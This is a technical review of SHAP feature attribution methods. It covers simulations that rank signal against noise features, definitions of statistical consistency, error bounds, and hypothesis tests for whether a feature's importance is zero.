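SHAP can rank a strong signal feature above many noise features. In another simulation, Svensson and colleagues generated 400 rows with 50 independent standard normal features and the outcome $y = \sin(\pi x_1) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance 1. They chose the settings of the boosted trees by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out rows. $x_1$ ranked clearly first, and its SHAP values followed the sine curve. The true score of $x_1$ is about 0.64, several times the largest noise score in the linear calculation, which is about 0.1. This is a single run with one strong signal, but the result agrees with the calculation.

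SHAP can also rank features better than a model's built-in importance score. For the causal forest in the 1,000-patient trial, SHAP ranked a predictive biomarker first in 32% of 500 simulations, compared with 20% for the forest's own score, which counts splits and gives more weight to those near the top of a tree. SHAP still failed in most simulations because the forest estimated the treatment effect poorly.

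Flexible models can make signal and noise features harder to tell apart. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) compares SHAP values from several models with the true effects in simulated data. All the models recovered the signal better with more rows. Random forests captured a non-linear effect well but also produced spurious effects for noise features. RuleSHAP, a Bayesian method that combines linear effects with rules taken from trees, was the best at identifying noise features and linear effects in small samples.

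Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compare boosted trees with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and use the labelled rows as context instead of fitting new parameters. The foundation models were better at identifying important features when importance meant a feature's predictive value by itself, but the two kinds of model were often about equally good when it meant the value a feature adds to all the others. The study uses importance scores other than SHAP, so it supports the general point that the choice of model matters but gives no success rate for SHAP.

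Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, compared six explanation methods, including three versions of SHAP, on 24 synthetic datasets of 1,000 rows and two features each. In half of the datasets the outcome depends on both features, and in the other half only on the first. LIME and a similar method gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature, so they recommend against using these methods when the data contain irrelevant features. That recommendation may not apply to data with many features, because with 990 noise features, LIME placed more signal features in the top ten than a single SHAP run did.

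No method in the benchmark matched the intended importance scores on average, but those scores are questionable. Ayad and colleagues set the irrelevant feature's correct score equal to its correlation with the relevant feature, so a method does better by assigning importance to a proxy. In eight of the datasets, they also flipped each label with probability one half, so no feature could predict the labels.

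One of their simpler results is more useful. In a dataset with uncorrelated features, only one noise feature, and no flipped labels, a single tree and a random forest both classified perfectly. But the tree's built-in importance score for the noise feature was 0, while the forest's was 0.16, so whether the feature got any credit depended on the choice of model.

Interactions are harder to find than single features because there are more candidates, with 50 features forming 1,225 pairs. In simulations with 1,000 rows, *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) checked whether the ten highest-scoring interactions included all the true ones. TreeSHAP succeeded in 0% to 15% of simulations, depending on the setting, while two other measures succeeded nearly every time. The test concerns signed interactions, which also specify the direction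 of each feature's effect, so it favours measures designed to find them.

The table compares the main simulations that rank individual features.

| Study | Process | Model | Sample size | Noise features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Ten features have class-dependent means | XGBoost | 600 | 990 | 4 signals in the top ten from one run, 8 with ten bootstrap runs |
| Claborne and colleagues | Infected or healthy cells, true features unknown | Two-branch neural network | 60 | 0 to 4,000 added | Ranking drifted further as noise increased |
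| Svensson and colleagues | Sine curve of one feature | Tuned XGBoost | 400 | 49 | Signal ranked first |
| Svensson and colleagues | Two features change the treatment effect, trial | Six effect estimators | 500 / 1,000 | 17 | A signal ranked first in 0–70% / 27–98% of simulations |
| Svensson and colleagues | Same, observational | Six effect estimators | 500 / 1,000 | 17 | A signal ranked first in 0–38% / 6–89% of simulations |
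| Ayad and colleagues | Outcome depends on one or both features | Single trees and random forests | 1,000 | 0 or 1 | No method matched the intended scores on average |

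## What would make an attribution method statistically consistent?

In most of the simulations so far, more rows of data gave better results. An attribution method is statistically consistent if its errors shrink to zero as the number of rows grows. But "consistent" has several meanings in this literature, and a method can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

### Three meanings of consistency

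Monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call "consistency", compares the attributions of two models, whatever the sample size.

Estimation consistency means that the estimated attributions converge to those of the true regression function as the number of rows $n$ grows:

$$E\bigl[(\hat\phi_j(X)-\phi_j(X))^2\bigr]\to 0\quad\text{for every feature } j.$$

Selection consistency also needs a rule that sorts the features into signal and noise. It requires $P(\hat S=S_0)\to 1$, where $\hat S$ is the set of features the rule labels as signal and $S_0$ is the true signal set.

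None of these properties implies another, as four simple methods show. In each case the features are independent and standard normal, and at least one is noise.

| Method | Monotonicity | Estimation consistency | Selection consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values of a linear fit when the outcome depends on $x_1^2$ | Yes | No | No |
| SHAP values of a linear fit to a linear process, keeping every non-zero feature | Yes | Yes | No |
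| The same with a lasso whose penalty stays fixed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Absolute SHAP values of the linear fit, with a suitable cut-off | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the coefficient of $x_1$ shrinks to zero just as a noise feature's does, so no amount of data can distinguish the two features. In the second row, the noise coefficients shrink to zero but are never exactly zero, so the rule keeps every noise feature at every sample size.

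For the lasso, suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0 and the penalty moves each estimate 0.2 toward zero. With enough data, the estimates become 0.8 and exactly 0. This correctly separates the signal feature from the noise feature, but the signal estimate stays 0.2 too low however much data is added. Monotonicity fails in the last row because SHAP guarantees it only for signed values.

### The target and the sources of error

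The target is $\phi_j(x;\mu_0,P)$, the marginal SHAP value of the true regression function when the unknown features come from the baseline distribution $P$. The definition has to include $P$ because a different baseline gives different SHAP values for the same function.

The software has only the fitted model $\hat f$ and a sample of $B$ background rows, whose distribution is $\hat P_B$. If it reports $\tilde\phi_j$, the total error is

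$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde\phi_j-\phi_j(\mu_0,P)={}&\bigl[\phi_j(\hat f,P)-\phi_j(\mu_0,P)\bigr] && \text{(model estimation)}\\
&+\bigl[\phi_j(\hat f,\hat P_B)-\phi_j(\hat f,P)\bigr] && \text{}\\
&+\bigl[\tilde\phi_j-\phi_j(\hat f,\hat P_B)\bigr] && \text{(approximate computation)}.
\end{aligned}$$

More training rows reduce the first error, more background rows reduce the second, and evaluating more feature subsets reduces the third. If any of these three numbers stays fixed while the others grow, some error will usually remain.

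For the function $\mu_0(x)=2x_1$ from the first section, the model error at $x_1=1$ is typically about 0.05 with 400 training rows and 0.005 with 40,000. With 100 background rows, the estimated mean of $x_1$ is typically off by 0.1, so the background error is about $2\times0.1=0.2$ at either training size.

This affects global scores much less. Shifting the baseline by 0.1 changes the average of $|X_1|$ from 0.798 to only 0.802, because most of the increases and decreases cancel. Background sampling also can't give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, so it is mainly a problem for explanations of individual cases.

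### Different explanations for the same case

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much an explanation changes when an analyst reruns SHAP. They computed five explanations per case on four datasets, each with 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP tutorials. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two explanations of the same neural network prediction differed on the most important feature 43% of the time.

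The budget of 1,024 subsets was enough to cover every combination of that dataset's ten features, so the choice of background rows is probably the main cause. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, the top feature stayed first in 96–97% of runs.

Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, and on the large ones it generally changed them less. The error split predicts this pattern if the training data grow and the background sample stays the same size.

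The numerical differences between explanations were small, but many features had nearly equal SHAP values, so small changes reordered them. Explanations of confident predictions weren't reliably more stable. Since the true features are unknown in these datasets, the results don't show how often a noise feature moved above a signal feature.

Using cluster centres as the background made the explanations much more repeatable, but it also changed the quantity being estimated. For a decision tree on the borrower data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features with those from the full training background. The difference exceeded their benchmark in 89% of comparisons when the background was cluster centres, and in 6% when it was randomly chosen rows.

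### Sampling subsets of features

Approximate computation is different because it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. As *FastSHAP* (2021) explains, Kernel SHAP treats SHAP values as the solution to a regression problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\;E_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2\Bigr]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j=v(\{1,\dots,d\})-v(\varnothing).$$

The subset $S$ is random, with probability proportional to $(d-1)/\bigl[\binom{d}{|S|}|S|(d-|S|)\bigr]$. The solution is exact if it uses all the subsets, but it can be badly wrong if it uses only a sample of them.

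A model that predicts $x_1x_2$ ignores feature 3. At the point (1, 1, 1), with a baseline row of zeros, the prediction is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both known and 0 otherwise, so the SHAP values $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the software samples only the subsets {1} and {2}, the prediction is 0 for both, and the best fit sets $\phi_1=\phi_2=0$. The three values must sum to 1, so $\phi_3=1$. Adding the complementary subsets, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, gives the correct values.

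*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) includes an option to sample each subset together with its complement. Its algorithm also estimates standard errors and stops when the largest is at most a set fraction of the range between the highest and lowest SHAP values. If the range is 2 and the fraction is 1%, the standard error can be as large as 0.02, which is too large to distinguish a SHAP value of 0.01 from zero.

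Kernel SHAP converges to the exact Shapley values as the number of sampled subsets grows, but *FastSHAP* notes that it often needs many samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced a related method, Leverage SHAP, and proved a guarantee of its accuracy. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved the first such guarantees for Kernel SHAP in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. Their bounds apply to a finite number of samples. In tests on decision trees, where they could compute the exact values, their methods had low errors with modest sample sizes.

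### A bound on the model error

Let $e=\hat f-\mu_0$ be the fitted model's error at each point. Marginal SHAP is linear in the function, so

$$\phi_j(\hat f)-\phi_j(\mu_0)=\phi_j(e).$$

The error in a SHAP value is therefore the SHAP value of the error function. To bound it, let $A$ be a set of features that contains $j$, and let $A^c$ be the remaining features. The Shapley weights stay the same if we reverse the order in which the features appear, so we can pair the terms differently and write

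$$\phi_j(e)=\sum_{A\ni j}w_A\,\bigl[v_e(A)-v_e(A^c)\bigr],$$

where $v_e(A)$ is the average error when only the features in $A$ are known. The weights $w_A$ are the usual ones for the subset $A$ without $j$, and they sum to one.

Now let $Q_A$ be the mixed distribution that takes the features in $A$ from one row and the rest from another, independent row. Under $Q_A$ the two blocks of features are independent. Apart from a shared constant, $v_e(A)$ and $v_e(A^c)$ are the main effects of these blocks. The constant cancels in the difference, and the variances of the two main effects add up to at most $E_{Q_A}[e^2]$. The blocks may be correlated in the real data, but $(a-b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$ always holds, so

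$$E\bigl[(v_e(A)-v_e(A^c))^2\bigr]\le 2\,E_{Q_A}[e^2].$$

The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. This gives the main bound:

$$E\bigl[(\phi_j(\hat f)-\phi_j(\mu_0))^2\bigr]\;\le\;2\max_{A\ni j}E_{Q_A}\bigl[(\hat f-\mu_0)^2\bigr].$$

The mean squared error of a SHAP value is at most twice the model's largest mean squared error over the mixed distributions, and the error in mean absolute SHAP is at most the square root of that bound. For instance, if the model's mean squared error is at most 0.0002 on every mixed distribution, no noise feature can have a mean absolute SHAP above 0.02.

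When the features are independent, every $Q_A$ is the data distribution. The equal-sharing rule then removes the factor of two, and a model that predicts well has accurate SHAP values on average. When the features are dependent, a model can be accurate on every row that occurs and wrong on the synthetic rows, so good predictions on real data don't guarantee accurate SHAP values. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. Marginal SHAP is stable if we measure the distance between two models over an average of the mixed distributions. If we measure it only on the data, marginal SHAP can be unstable or not well defined.

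### How much overlap is enough?

The data must contain enough of the combinations of feature values that appear in the mixed distributions. If no combination is more than $C$ times as common under any mixed distribution $Q_A$ as in the data, the model's mean squared error on each $Q_A$ is at most $C$ times its mean squared error on the data. The SHAP error is then at most $2C$ times the model's mean squared error on the data.

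Suppose two fair binary features match in 98% of rows. The two mismatched combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), each make up 1% of the data but 25% of the mixed distribution, so $C=25$. A model that is off by 0.3 on the mismatches and perfect elsewhere has a mean squared error of 0.0018 on the data and 0.045 on the mixed distribution. If the features always matched, no finite $C$ would exist, and no amount of data would determine the regression function at the mismatches.

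Whitehouse and colleagues use a weaker condition. The ratio of the mixed density to the data density, $\omega_A$, may be unbounded, but the average of $\omega_A^k$ must be finite for some $k>2$. This excludes some ordinary cases, although they describe it as mild. For two normal features with correlation $\rho$, the average is finite only if $|\rho|<1/k$, so the condition requires a correlation between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. It is easier to meet when the features have a limited range.

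A finite average of $\omega_A^2$ gives the bound

$$E_{Q_A}[e^2]=E[\omega_A e^2]\le\sqrt{E[\omega_A^2]}\,\sqrt{E[e^4]}.$$

The model must then have a small average fourth-power error on the data, which penalizes rare large mistakes much more than the usual squared error does.

Conditional SHAP doesn't need overlap. Each step in its formula changes the expected error from $E[e\mid X_S]$ to $E[e\mid X_{S\cup j}]$, and the mean square of that change is at most $E[e^2]$ on the data. So if we know the conditional distributions, the mean squared error of the conditional SHAP values is at most the model's ordinary mean squared error.

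Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features and treating each group as a single player. If the groups are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP give each group the same value, and both are stable. An analyst could then tell that a group contains signal, but not which of its features carry it.

### Shapley curves

Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022), in *Shapley Curves*, prove estimation consistency for conditional SHAP. Their target is the SHAP value of the true regression function at every point, with

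$$v(S)=E[Y\mid X_S=x_S].$$

Two estimators use local linear regression, which predicts at a point by fitting a line or plane that gives nearby rows more weight. The component-based estimator runs a separate regression for each of the $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. The integration-based estimator fits only the full model and averages over the features outside each subset, using conditional densities that the theory assumes are known.

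The proofs assume that the regression function and the feature density are smooth, that the density is bounded and never close to zero, and that the outcome noise has finite variance. Under these conditions, the mean integrated squared error, which adds up the squared error over the whole curve, falls at the rate $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for both estimators. No estimator can achieve a better rate for all functions of this smoothness. If the function is additive and the features are independent, the rate improves to $n^{-4/5}$ for any number of features.

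| Setting | Rate | Increase in rows needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features | $n^{-4/7}$ | 3.4 times |
| 10 features | $n^{-2/7}$ | 11 times |
| 20 features | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Additive function, independent features | $n^{-4/5}$ | 2.4 times |

The proof has an awkward implication for noise features. The full regression has the most features and converges most slowly, so its error dominates. For the component-based estimator,

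$$\hat\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x)\approx\frac1d\bigl(\hat\mu(x)-\mu_0(x)\bigr)$$

for every feature $j$, where $\hat\mu$ is the full regression estimate. A pure noise feature therefore gets the same share of the estimation error as a strong signal feature.

In the simulations, three normally distributed features have a correlation of 0 or 0.8. The additive function is $-\sin(2x_1)+\cos(2x_2)+x_3$, and a second function includes an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The table gives some of the average errors over 6,000 repetitions.

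| Function and correlation | Rows | $x_1$, component-based | $x_1$, integration-based | $x_3$, component-based | $x_3$, integration-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 0 | 300 | 8.84 | 14.79 | 3.05 | 0.34 |
| Additive, 0 | 2,000 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Interaction, 0.8 | 300 | 10.85 | 12.04 | 3.16 | 1.81 |
| Interaction, 0.8 | 2,000 | 3.27 | 2.86 | 1.05 | 0.49 |

More rows reduced the errors throughout. The component-based estimator was usually better for the curved effects, because the integration-based estimator uses one degree of smoothing for every subset. The integration-based estimator was much better for the linear effect of $x_3$, where heavy smoothing is an advantage. The errors fell even though the normal distribution violates the condition on the density, so convergence doesn't seem to strictly require that condition. But all three features are signal, so the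 simulations don't test what happens to noise features.

*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) shows that a random forest's Gini importance scores are Shapley values under some conditions. The reason is easiest to see in trees that pick each splitting feature at random and make one branch per category, grown on unlimited data with categorical features. Each path then splits on the features in random order, so a feature's average reduction in impurity is its Shapley value in a game where the payoff is the total reduction. A pure noise feature gets exactly zero in this game, but a proxy gets a positive score because it reduces impurity whenever it comes before the signal feature.

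### From estimation to selection

Even perfect estimation consistency doesn't tell an analyst where to draw the line between signal and noise. Let $r_n$ be a bound that holds for the errors of all the estimated importance scores, with probability tending to one. Noise features then score at most $r_n$. If the weakest signal feature has a true score of $I_{\min}$, every signal feature scores at least $I_{\min}-r_n$. A cut-off $t_n$ sorts all the features correctly if

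$$r_n<t_n<I_{\min}-r_n.$$

For a fixed set of signal features, this eventually holds if the cut-off shrinks to zero more slowly than the error does. The table shows what happens otherwise in the linear model from the previous section, where the signal feature has a true mean absolute SHAP of 0.08. Each cell gives the chance that the rule keeps a particular noise feature, followed by the chance that it keeps the signal feature.

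| Cut-off for mean absolute SHAP | 400 rows | 1,600 rows | 6,400 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| $1.56/\sqrt n$ | 5% / 52% | 5% / 98% | 5% / 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% / 31% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 2% |
| $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ | 0.2% / 14% | 0.07% / 72% | 0.02% / 100% |

The second cut-off shrinks at the same rate as the error, so it always keeps 5% of the noise features. The fixed cut-off of 0.1 is above the signal's true score, so the rule becomes more likely to reject the signal as the data grow. Only the last cut-off separates signal from noise features in the limit, although at 400 rows it usually misses the signal.

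The true scores must also separate signal features from noise features. Conditional SHAP gives positive scores to noise features that are proxies for signal features, so a cut-off that shrinks to zero will eventually select them. An estimator of Shapley curves can therefore estimate the curves consistently without selecting features consistently. Marginal SHAP can instead miss a signal feature if its true score on the data is zero, which can happen when some combinations of feature values never occur.

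Ordinary SHAP practice meets few of these conditions. Analysts typically plot the highest-ranked features or keep a fixed number of them, and neither choice depends on the size of the error. They rarely know how accurate the model is on the mixed distributions, so they can't calculate $r_n$. For flexible models, $r_n$ may also shrink much more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, which would make the last cut-off in the table too low. Analysts can't know $I_{\min}$ from the data alone, but they could at least report the smallest signal that a given cut-off would reliably detect.

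### Shapley regressions

Joseph (2024), in *From interpretability to inference*, proposes a different rule, and claims that it can recover the true data-generating process from noisy data. The method fits a model to training data, computes SHAP values for separate test rows, and regresses the test outcomes on those values:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k\,\hat\phi_k(x_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

According to the theorem, the true coefficient $\beta_k$ is 1 if component $k$ belongs to the process and 0 if it is noise. The theory assumes that the rows are independent, that the data include every feature in the process, and that the model's predictions converge to the true function.

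The model's error must also shrink at least as fast as the error of an average, which often isn't the case for flexible models. Joseph's solution is to divide the data into more parts, hold out one part at a time and train on the rest. If the model's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the formula requires 101 parts for 10,000 rows. The model's error of about 0.1 then matches the sampling error in a test part of about 100 rows, but the model is hardly more accurate than before. If the analyst pools all 10,000 test rows, the sampling error falls to about 0.01 and the model's error is again much larger.

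The proof that SHAP values converge assumes independent features. This is described as a simplification, but the assumption matters for marginal SHAP because accurate predictions guarantee accurate SHAP values only if the data overlap enough with the distributions created by mixing feature values from different observations.

A simple case also casts doubt on the claim that noise coefficients converge to zero. Suppose a linear model gives a pure noise feature a coefficient of 0.05 in the training data, and a regression on the test data would give it 0.03. The Shapley regression coefficient is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. With four times as many rows in both datasets, both coefficients would typically halve, so their ratio would be no closer to zero. A test at the 5% level is still valid, but it keeps about 5% of the noise features at every sample size. Consistent selection would require a level that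 gets stricter as the sample grows.

Joseph's simulation fits this calculation. The outcome is $t+tz_1+z_1z_2$ plus a little noise, where $t$ is a random treatment (0 or 1) and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent normal features. A random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network all learned the three real components, whose coefficients approached 1. The coefficients of the spurious components showed no pattern of convergence, although their 99% confidence intervals always included zero. The models needed between a few hundred and a thousand rows to distinguish the real components from the spurious ones.

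This simulation tests whether the method can separate real components from spurious ones, not signal features from noise features, because all three inputs are signal features. Which components are real depends on the baseline. $z_1$ has no main effect when the baseline is the untreated cases, but its main effect would be $z_1/2$ if the baseline were the whole population, because half of the cases receive the treatment.

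The results on real data were less clear. Joseph reanalysed an experiment in which about a thousand people read one of two summaries of a central bank announcement and then took a comprehension test. Among those who read the simpler summary, the coefficient on the estimated treatment effect ranged from 0.24 to 1.52 across seven models and was significantly above zero at the 5% level for only three.

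## Can one test whether a feature's SHAP importance is zero?

A cut-off on SHAP importance would be more useful with a known error rate, such as keeping a given noise feature only 5% of the time. Attaching a standard error to mean absolute SHAP and keeping every feature whose confidence interval excludes zero does not achieve this, because errors in the fitted model can only push a noise feature's score above zero, as the first section explained.

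In the linear model from the earlier sections, with 400 rows, a noise feature gets a coefficient $b$ with a typical size of 0.05. Its absolute SHAP values, $|b\,x|$, have a mean of $0.80\,|b|$, which is the feature's importance score, and a standard deviation of $0.60\,|b|$. If we treat the 400 values as a sample, the standard error of the mean is $0.60\,|b|/20 = 0.03\,|b|$, so the score is more than 26 standard errors above zero. This ratio doesn't depend on $b$, so the test finds non-zero importance for every noise feature with a non-zero coefficient. The standard error covers the variation between rows but not the estimation error in $b$, and that error is the only reason the score isn't zero.

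### Correcting the estimate

Whitehouse and colleagues construct intervals that also account for error in the fitted model. Their target is $\theta_p = E|\phi(X)|^p$, where $\phi$ is a feature's marginal SHAP value in the true regression function. This is mean absolute SHAP for $p = 1$ and mean squared SHAP for $p = 2$. They assume that feature values from different rows can occur together in any combination, so the null hypothesis $\theta_p = 0$ means that the regression function doesn't use the feature. The null hypothesis is therefore true for a proxy but false for a suppressor.

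The plug-in estimate of mean squared SHAP replaces $\phi$ with an estimate $\hat\phi$ and averages the squares. Its error in one row is

$$\hat\phi^2 - \phi^2 = 2\phi(\hat\phi - \phi) + (\hat\phi - \phi)^2.$$

If the true value is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.01. The larger term, the first-order bias, is proportional to the error in $\hat\phi$. The interval is valid only if this bias shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is generally impossible even for a simple model of the correct form.

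Whitehouse and colleagues remove this bias with two correction terms. For two independent rows, $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$, they compute

$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p + \hat\gamma(X)\bigl\{\psi(X, X'; \hat\mu) - \hat\phi(X)\bigr\} + \hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y' - \hat\mu(X')\bigr\}$$

and average the result over all pairs of rows. Here $\hat\mu$ is the fitted regression, and $\psi(X, X'; \hat\mu)$ is its SHAP value for row $X$ with $X'$ as the only baseline row. The term with $\hat\gamma$ corrects differences between the estimated SHAP values and those of the fitted regression. The term with $\hat\alpha$ corrects the fitted regression itself, using its errors on real outcomes. The weight $\gamma$ is the derivative of $|\phi|^p$, which is $2\phi$ for mean squared SHAP. The weight $\alpha$ also depends on how common each combination of feature values is in the data compared with the mixed distributions.

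For example, suppose there is one standard normal feature $x$, the true regression function is $0.5x$, and the fitted regression is $0.6x$. The true mean squared SHAP is 0.25 and the plug-in estimate is 0.36. If $\hat\phi$ is the exact SHAP value of the fitted regression, the $\hat\gamma$ term averages zero. The residuals have a slope of $-0.1$ in $x$ and $\hat\alpha$ is $1.2x$, so the $\hat\alpha$ term averages $-0.12$. The corrected estimate is therefore $0.36 - 0.12 = 0.24$, and the remaining error of 0.01 is the square of the error in the slope.

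Because only squares and products of errors remain, the estimated SHAP values no longer need to be impossibly accurate. Their error only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, or roughly 0.1 with 10,000 rows. The theorem also requires a bounded outcome, enough overlap between the data and the mixed distributions, and separate rows for fitting the models and computing the average.

Mean absolute SHAP is harder to test because $|\phi|$ has no derivative at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta = 10$, a SHAP value of 0.5 hardly changes, 0.05 becomes 0.023, and zero stays zero. A larger $\beta$ reduces the distortion but makes the function bend more sharply near zero, which magnifies errors in the estimated SHAP values $\hat\phi$. If small SHAP values aren't unusually common, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but more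 slowly than $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. The errors in $\hat\phi$ must then shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$, which is roughly 0.03 with 10,000 rows. Since the mean squared and mean absolute scores are zero for the same features, an analyst only testing for zero should use the mean squared score.

### Why zero is a special case

The usual interval assumes that the estimate, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, has an approximately normal distribution with a positive variance. For a noise feature, $\phi$ is zero in every row, so the true weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are zero too. The limiting variance is then zero, and the normal approximation fails. The estimated variance also shrinks to zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the interval's error rate.

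Suppose the analyst fits the linear model on 400 rows and computes the average on another 400. A noise feature has a slope of $b$ in the first set and $e$ in the second. The corrected estimate of its mean squared SHAP is approximately $b(2e - b)$, with an estimated standard error of $2|b|/20$. Ignoring its sign, their ratio has a variance of 1.25 around zero instead of 1, so a nominal 95% interval misses zero in about 8% of samples. In most of these, the whole interval lies below zero, even though a mean square cannot be negative. The interval lies entirely above zero in only about 1% of all samples. The failure is mild here, but it could be worse for more flexible models.

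Whitehouse and colleagues solve this problem by replacing the estimated standard deviation, $\hat\sigma$, with a chosen constant $c$ whenever $\hat\sigma$ falls below $c$. (Their published formula takes the smaller of the two, but the argument works only with the larger.) The interval then extends at least $1.96\,c/\sqrt n$ on each side of the estimate. For an irrelevant feature, the estimate shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so the probability that the interval contains zero tends to one. For a relevant feature whose standard deviation is less than $c$, the interval is wider than necessary.

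This also gives a rule for selecting features, which is to keep those whose intervals lie entirely above zero. Under the theorem's conditions, this rule is selection consistent. Any positive constant $c$ works in theory, but the choice matters in practice. With 400 rows and $c = 0.5$, the interval extends 0.049 on each side, so a feature with a mean squared SHAP of 0.04 will usually fail the test. With $c = 0.1$, the interval extends only about 0.01 on each side, but $c$ is then no larger than the typical $\hat\sigma$ of a noise feature in the linear example, so it provides little protection.

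The published simulation measures how well neural networks learn the SHAP values of one feature, $x_2$, with and without a similar correction, but it doesn't test these intervals. The data have five correlated normal features, and the outcome depends non-linearly on the first three. With the correction and all the data used for both fitting steps, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 with 500 rows to 0.14 with 20,000. With no correction and separate data for each step, it fell from 1.75 to 0.29. The two versions also differ in how they use the data, so the correction accounts for only part of the gap, although Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy.

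Even the better version may learn too slowly for the theorem to apply. Its root mean squared error should fall by a factor of more than 2.5 between 500 and 20,000 rows, but it fell by a factor of 2.2. The simulation had only six repetitions, so this shortfall could be due to chance. Features 4 and 5 are noise, but the simulation doesn't estimate their SHAP values, so it provides no false-positive rate. The researchers leave tests of feature relevance for future work.

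### Testing the whole curve

Squaring SHAP values or taking their absolute values creates the problem at zero, so another option is to test the signed values directly. In the linear example, this means testing the slope $b$, whose error is normal whether or not the true slope is zero. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, extend this idea to curves. Their value function is the average treatment effect given the known features, so their Shapley values are conditional SHAP values of the treatment effect. The null hypothesis is that a feature's Shapley value is zero for everyone.

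A curve can be too irregular to estimate with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so they smooth it first. For each case, they average the curve over the population with a kernel that gives more weight to similar cases. They then measure the overall size of the smoothed curve and compare it with a bootstrap estimate of the size that would arise by chance. The errors in the smoothed curve have a normal limit with a positive variance even under the null hypothesis, so the test has the correct error rate in large samples.

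Whitehouse and colleagues object that the smoothed curve may be very far from the true one. This is a fair criticism of any estimate of the feature's importance, and Morzywołek and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals describe the smoothed curve. But it doesn't affect the test for zero, because with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian on a bounded range, the smoothed curve is zero everywhere only if the true curve is.

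The same method can test leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the predicted treatment effect when a feature is added to all the others. A proxy has zero leave-one-out importance but usually nonzero Shapley importance. In the paper's main simulation, five features have a common correlation of 0, 0.4 or 0.8, and in one setting the treatment effect doesn't depend on $x_1$. When the features are correlated, $x_1$ still has zero leave-one-out importance, but its Shapley importance is nonzero because it carries information about the other four.

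Over 1,000 repetitions with 250 to 2,000 patients, the test controlled false positives well. Its power was low in small samples but improved substantially with more data. Approximating the Shapley values from 40 random feature orders worked about as well as computing them exactly. A competing leave-one-out test had too many false positives at these sample sizes, but it was better at detecting a rapidly oscillating effect, which smoothing tends to remove.

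In data from 597 participants in a Covid vaccine trial, the Shapley version gave evidence that country and antibody level before vaccination changed the vaccine's effect on antibodies. Under the leave-one-out definition, two measurements that carry the same information could both appear unimportant.

Morzywołek and colleagues point out that replacing the treatment effect with the average outcome gives a test for ordinary regression. The null hypothesis would be that a feature's conditional SHAP value in the regression function is zero everywhere, so with enough data the test would reject it for most proxies.

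### Testing predictive power

An earlier paper, *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020), divides up predictive power instead of individual predictions. It sets $v(S)$ to the best predictive performance any model can achieve with the features in $S$, such as the largest possible $R^2$ (the share of variance explained). The resulting Shapley value, called the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), is zero only if the feature adds no predictive power to any subset of the others, so an informative proxy has a nonzero SPVIM.

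Computing the importance exactly would require fitting a model for every subset of features. Williamson and Feng instead sample a number of subsets proportional to the number of rows, fit a model for each distinct subset, and estimate the importance by weighted least squares. Sampling rows and sampling subsets each contribute to the variance of the estimate. They prove that sampling more subsets would improve the precision by at most a constant factor.

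For an unimportant feature, the variance from sampling rows is zero, which is the same problem as before. The proposed solution is to split the data. The test uses one part to estimate the sum of the feature's importance and a baseline, the performance of a model without features. It uses the other part to estimate the baseline alone, then compares the two estimates. Adding the baseline helps only if its estimate varies between samples. The accuracy of always predicting the most common class varies, but the $R^2$ of a constant prediction is always about zero. With $R^2$, the random choice of subsets probably provides most of the variance that the test needs.

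The simulation has 200 normally distributed features and 500 to 4,000 rows. Three features affect the outcome directly through step functions, four are proxies, and the remaining 193 are pure noise. The table gives the true importance of the first seven.

| Feature | Role | True SPVIM |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Signal | 0.19 |
| $x_3$ | Signal | 0.29 |
| $x_5$ | Signal | 0.23 |
| $x_{11}$ | Proxy for $x_1$, correlation 0.7 | 0.04 |
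| $x_{12}$, $x_{13}$ | Proxies for $x_3$, correlation 0.3 | 0.01 each |
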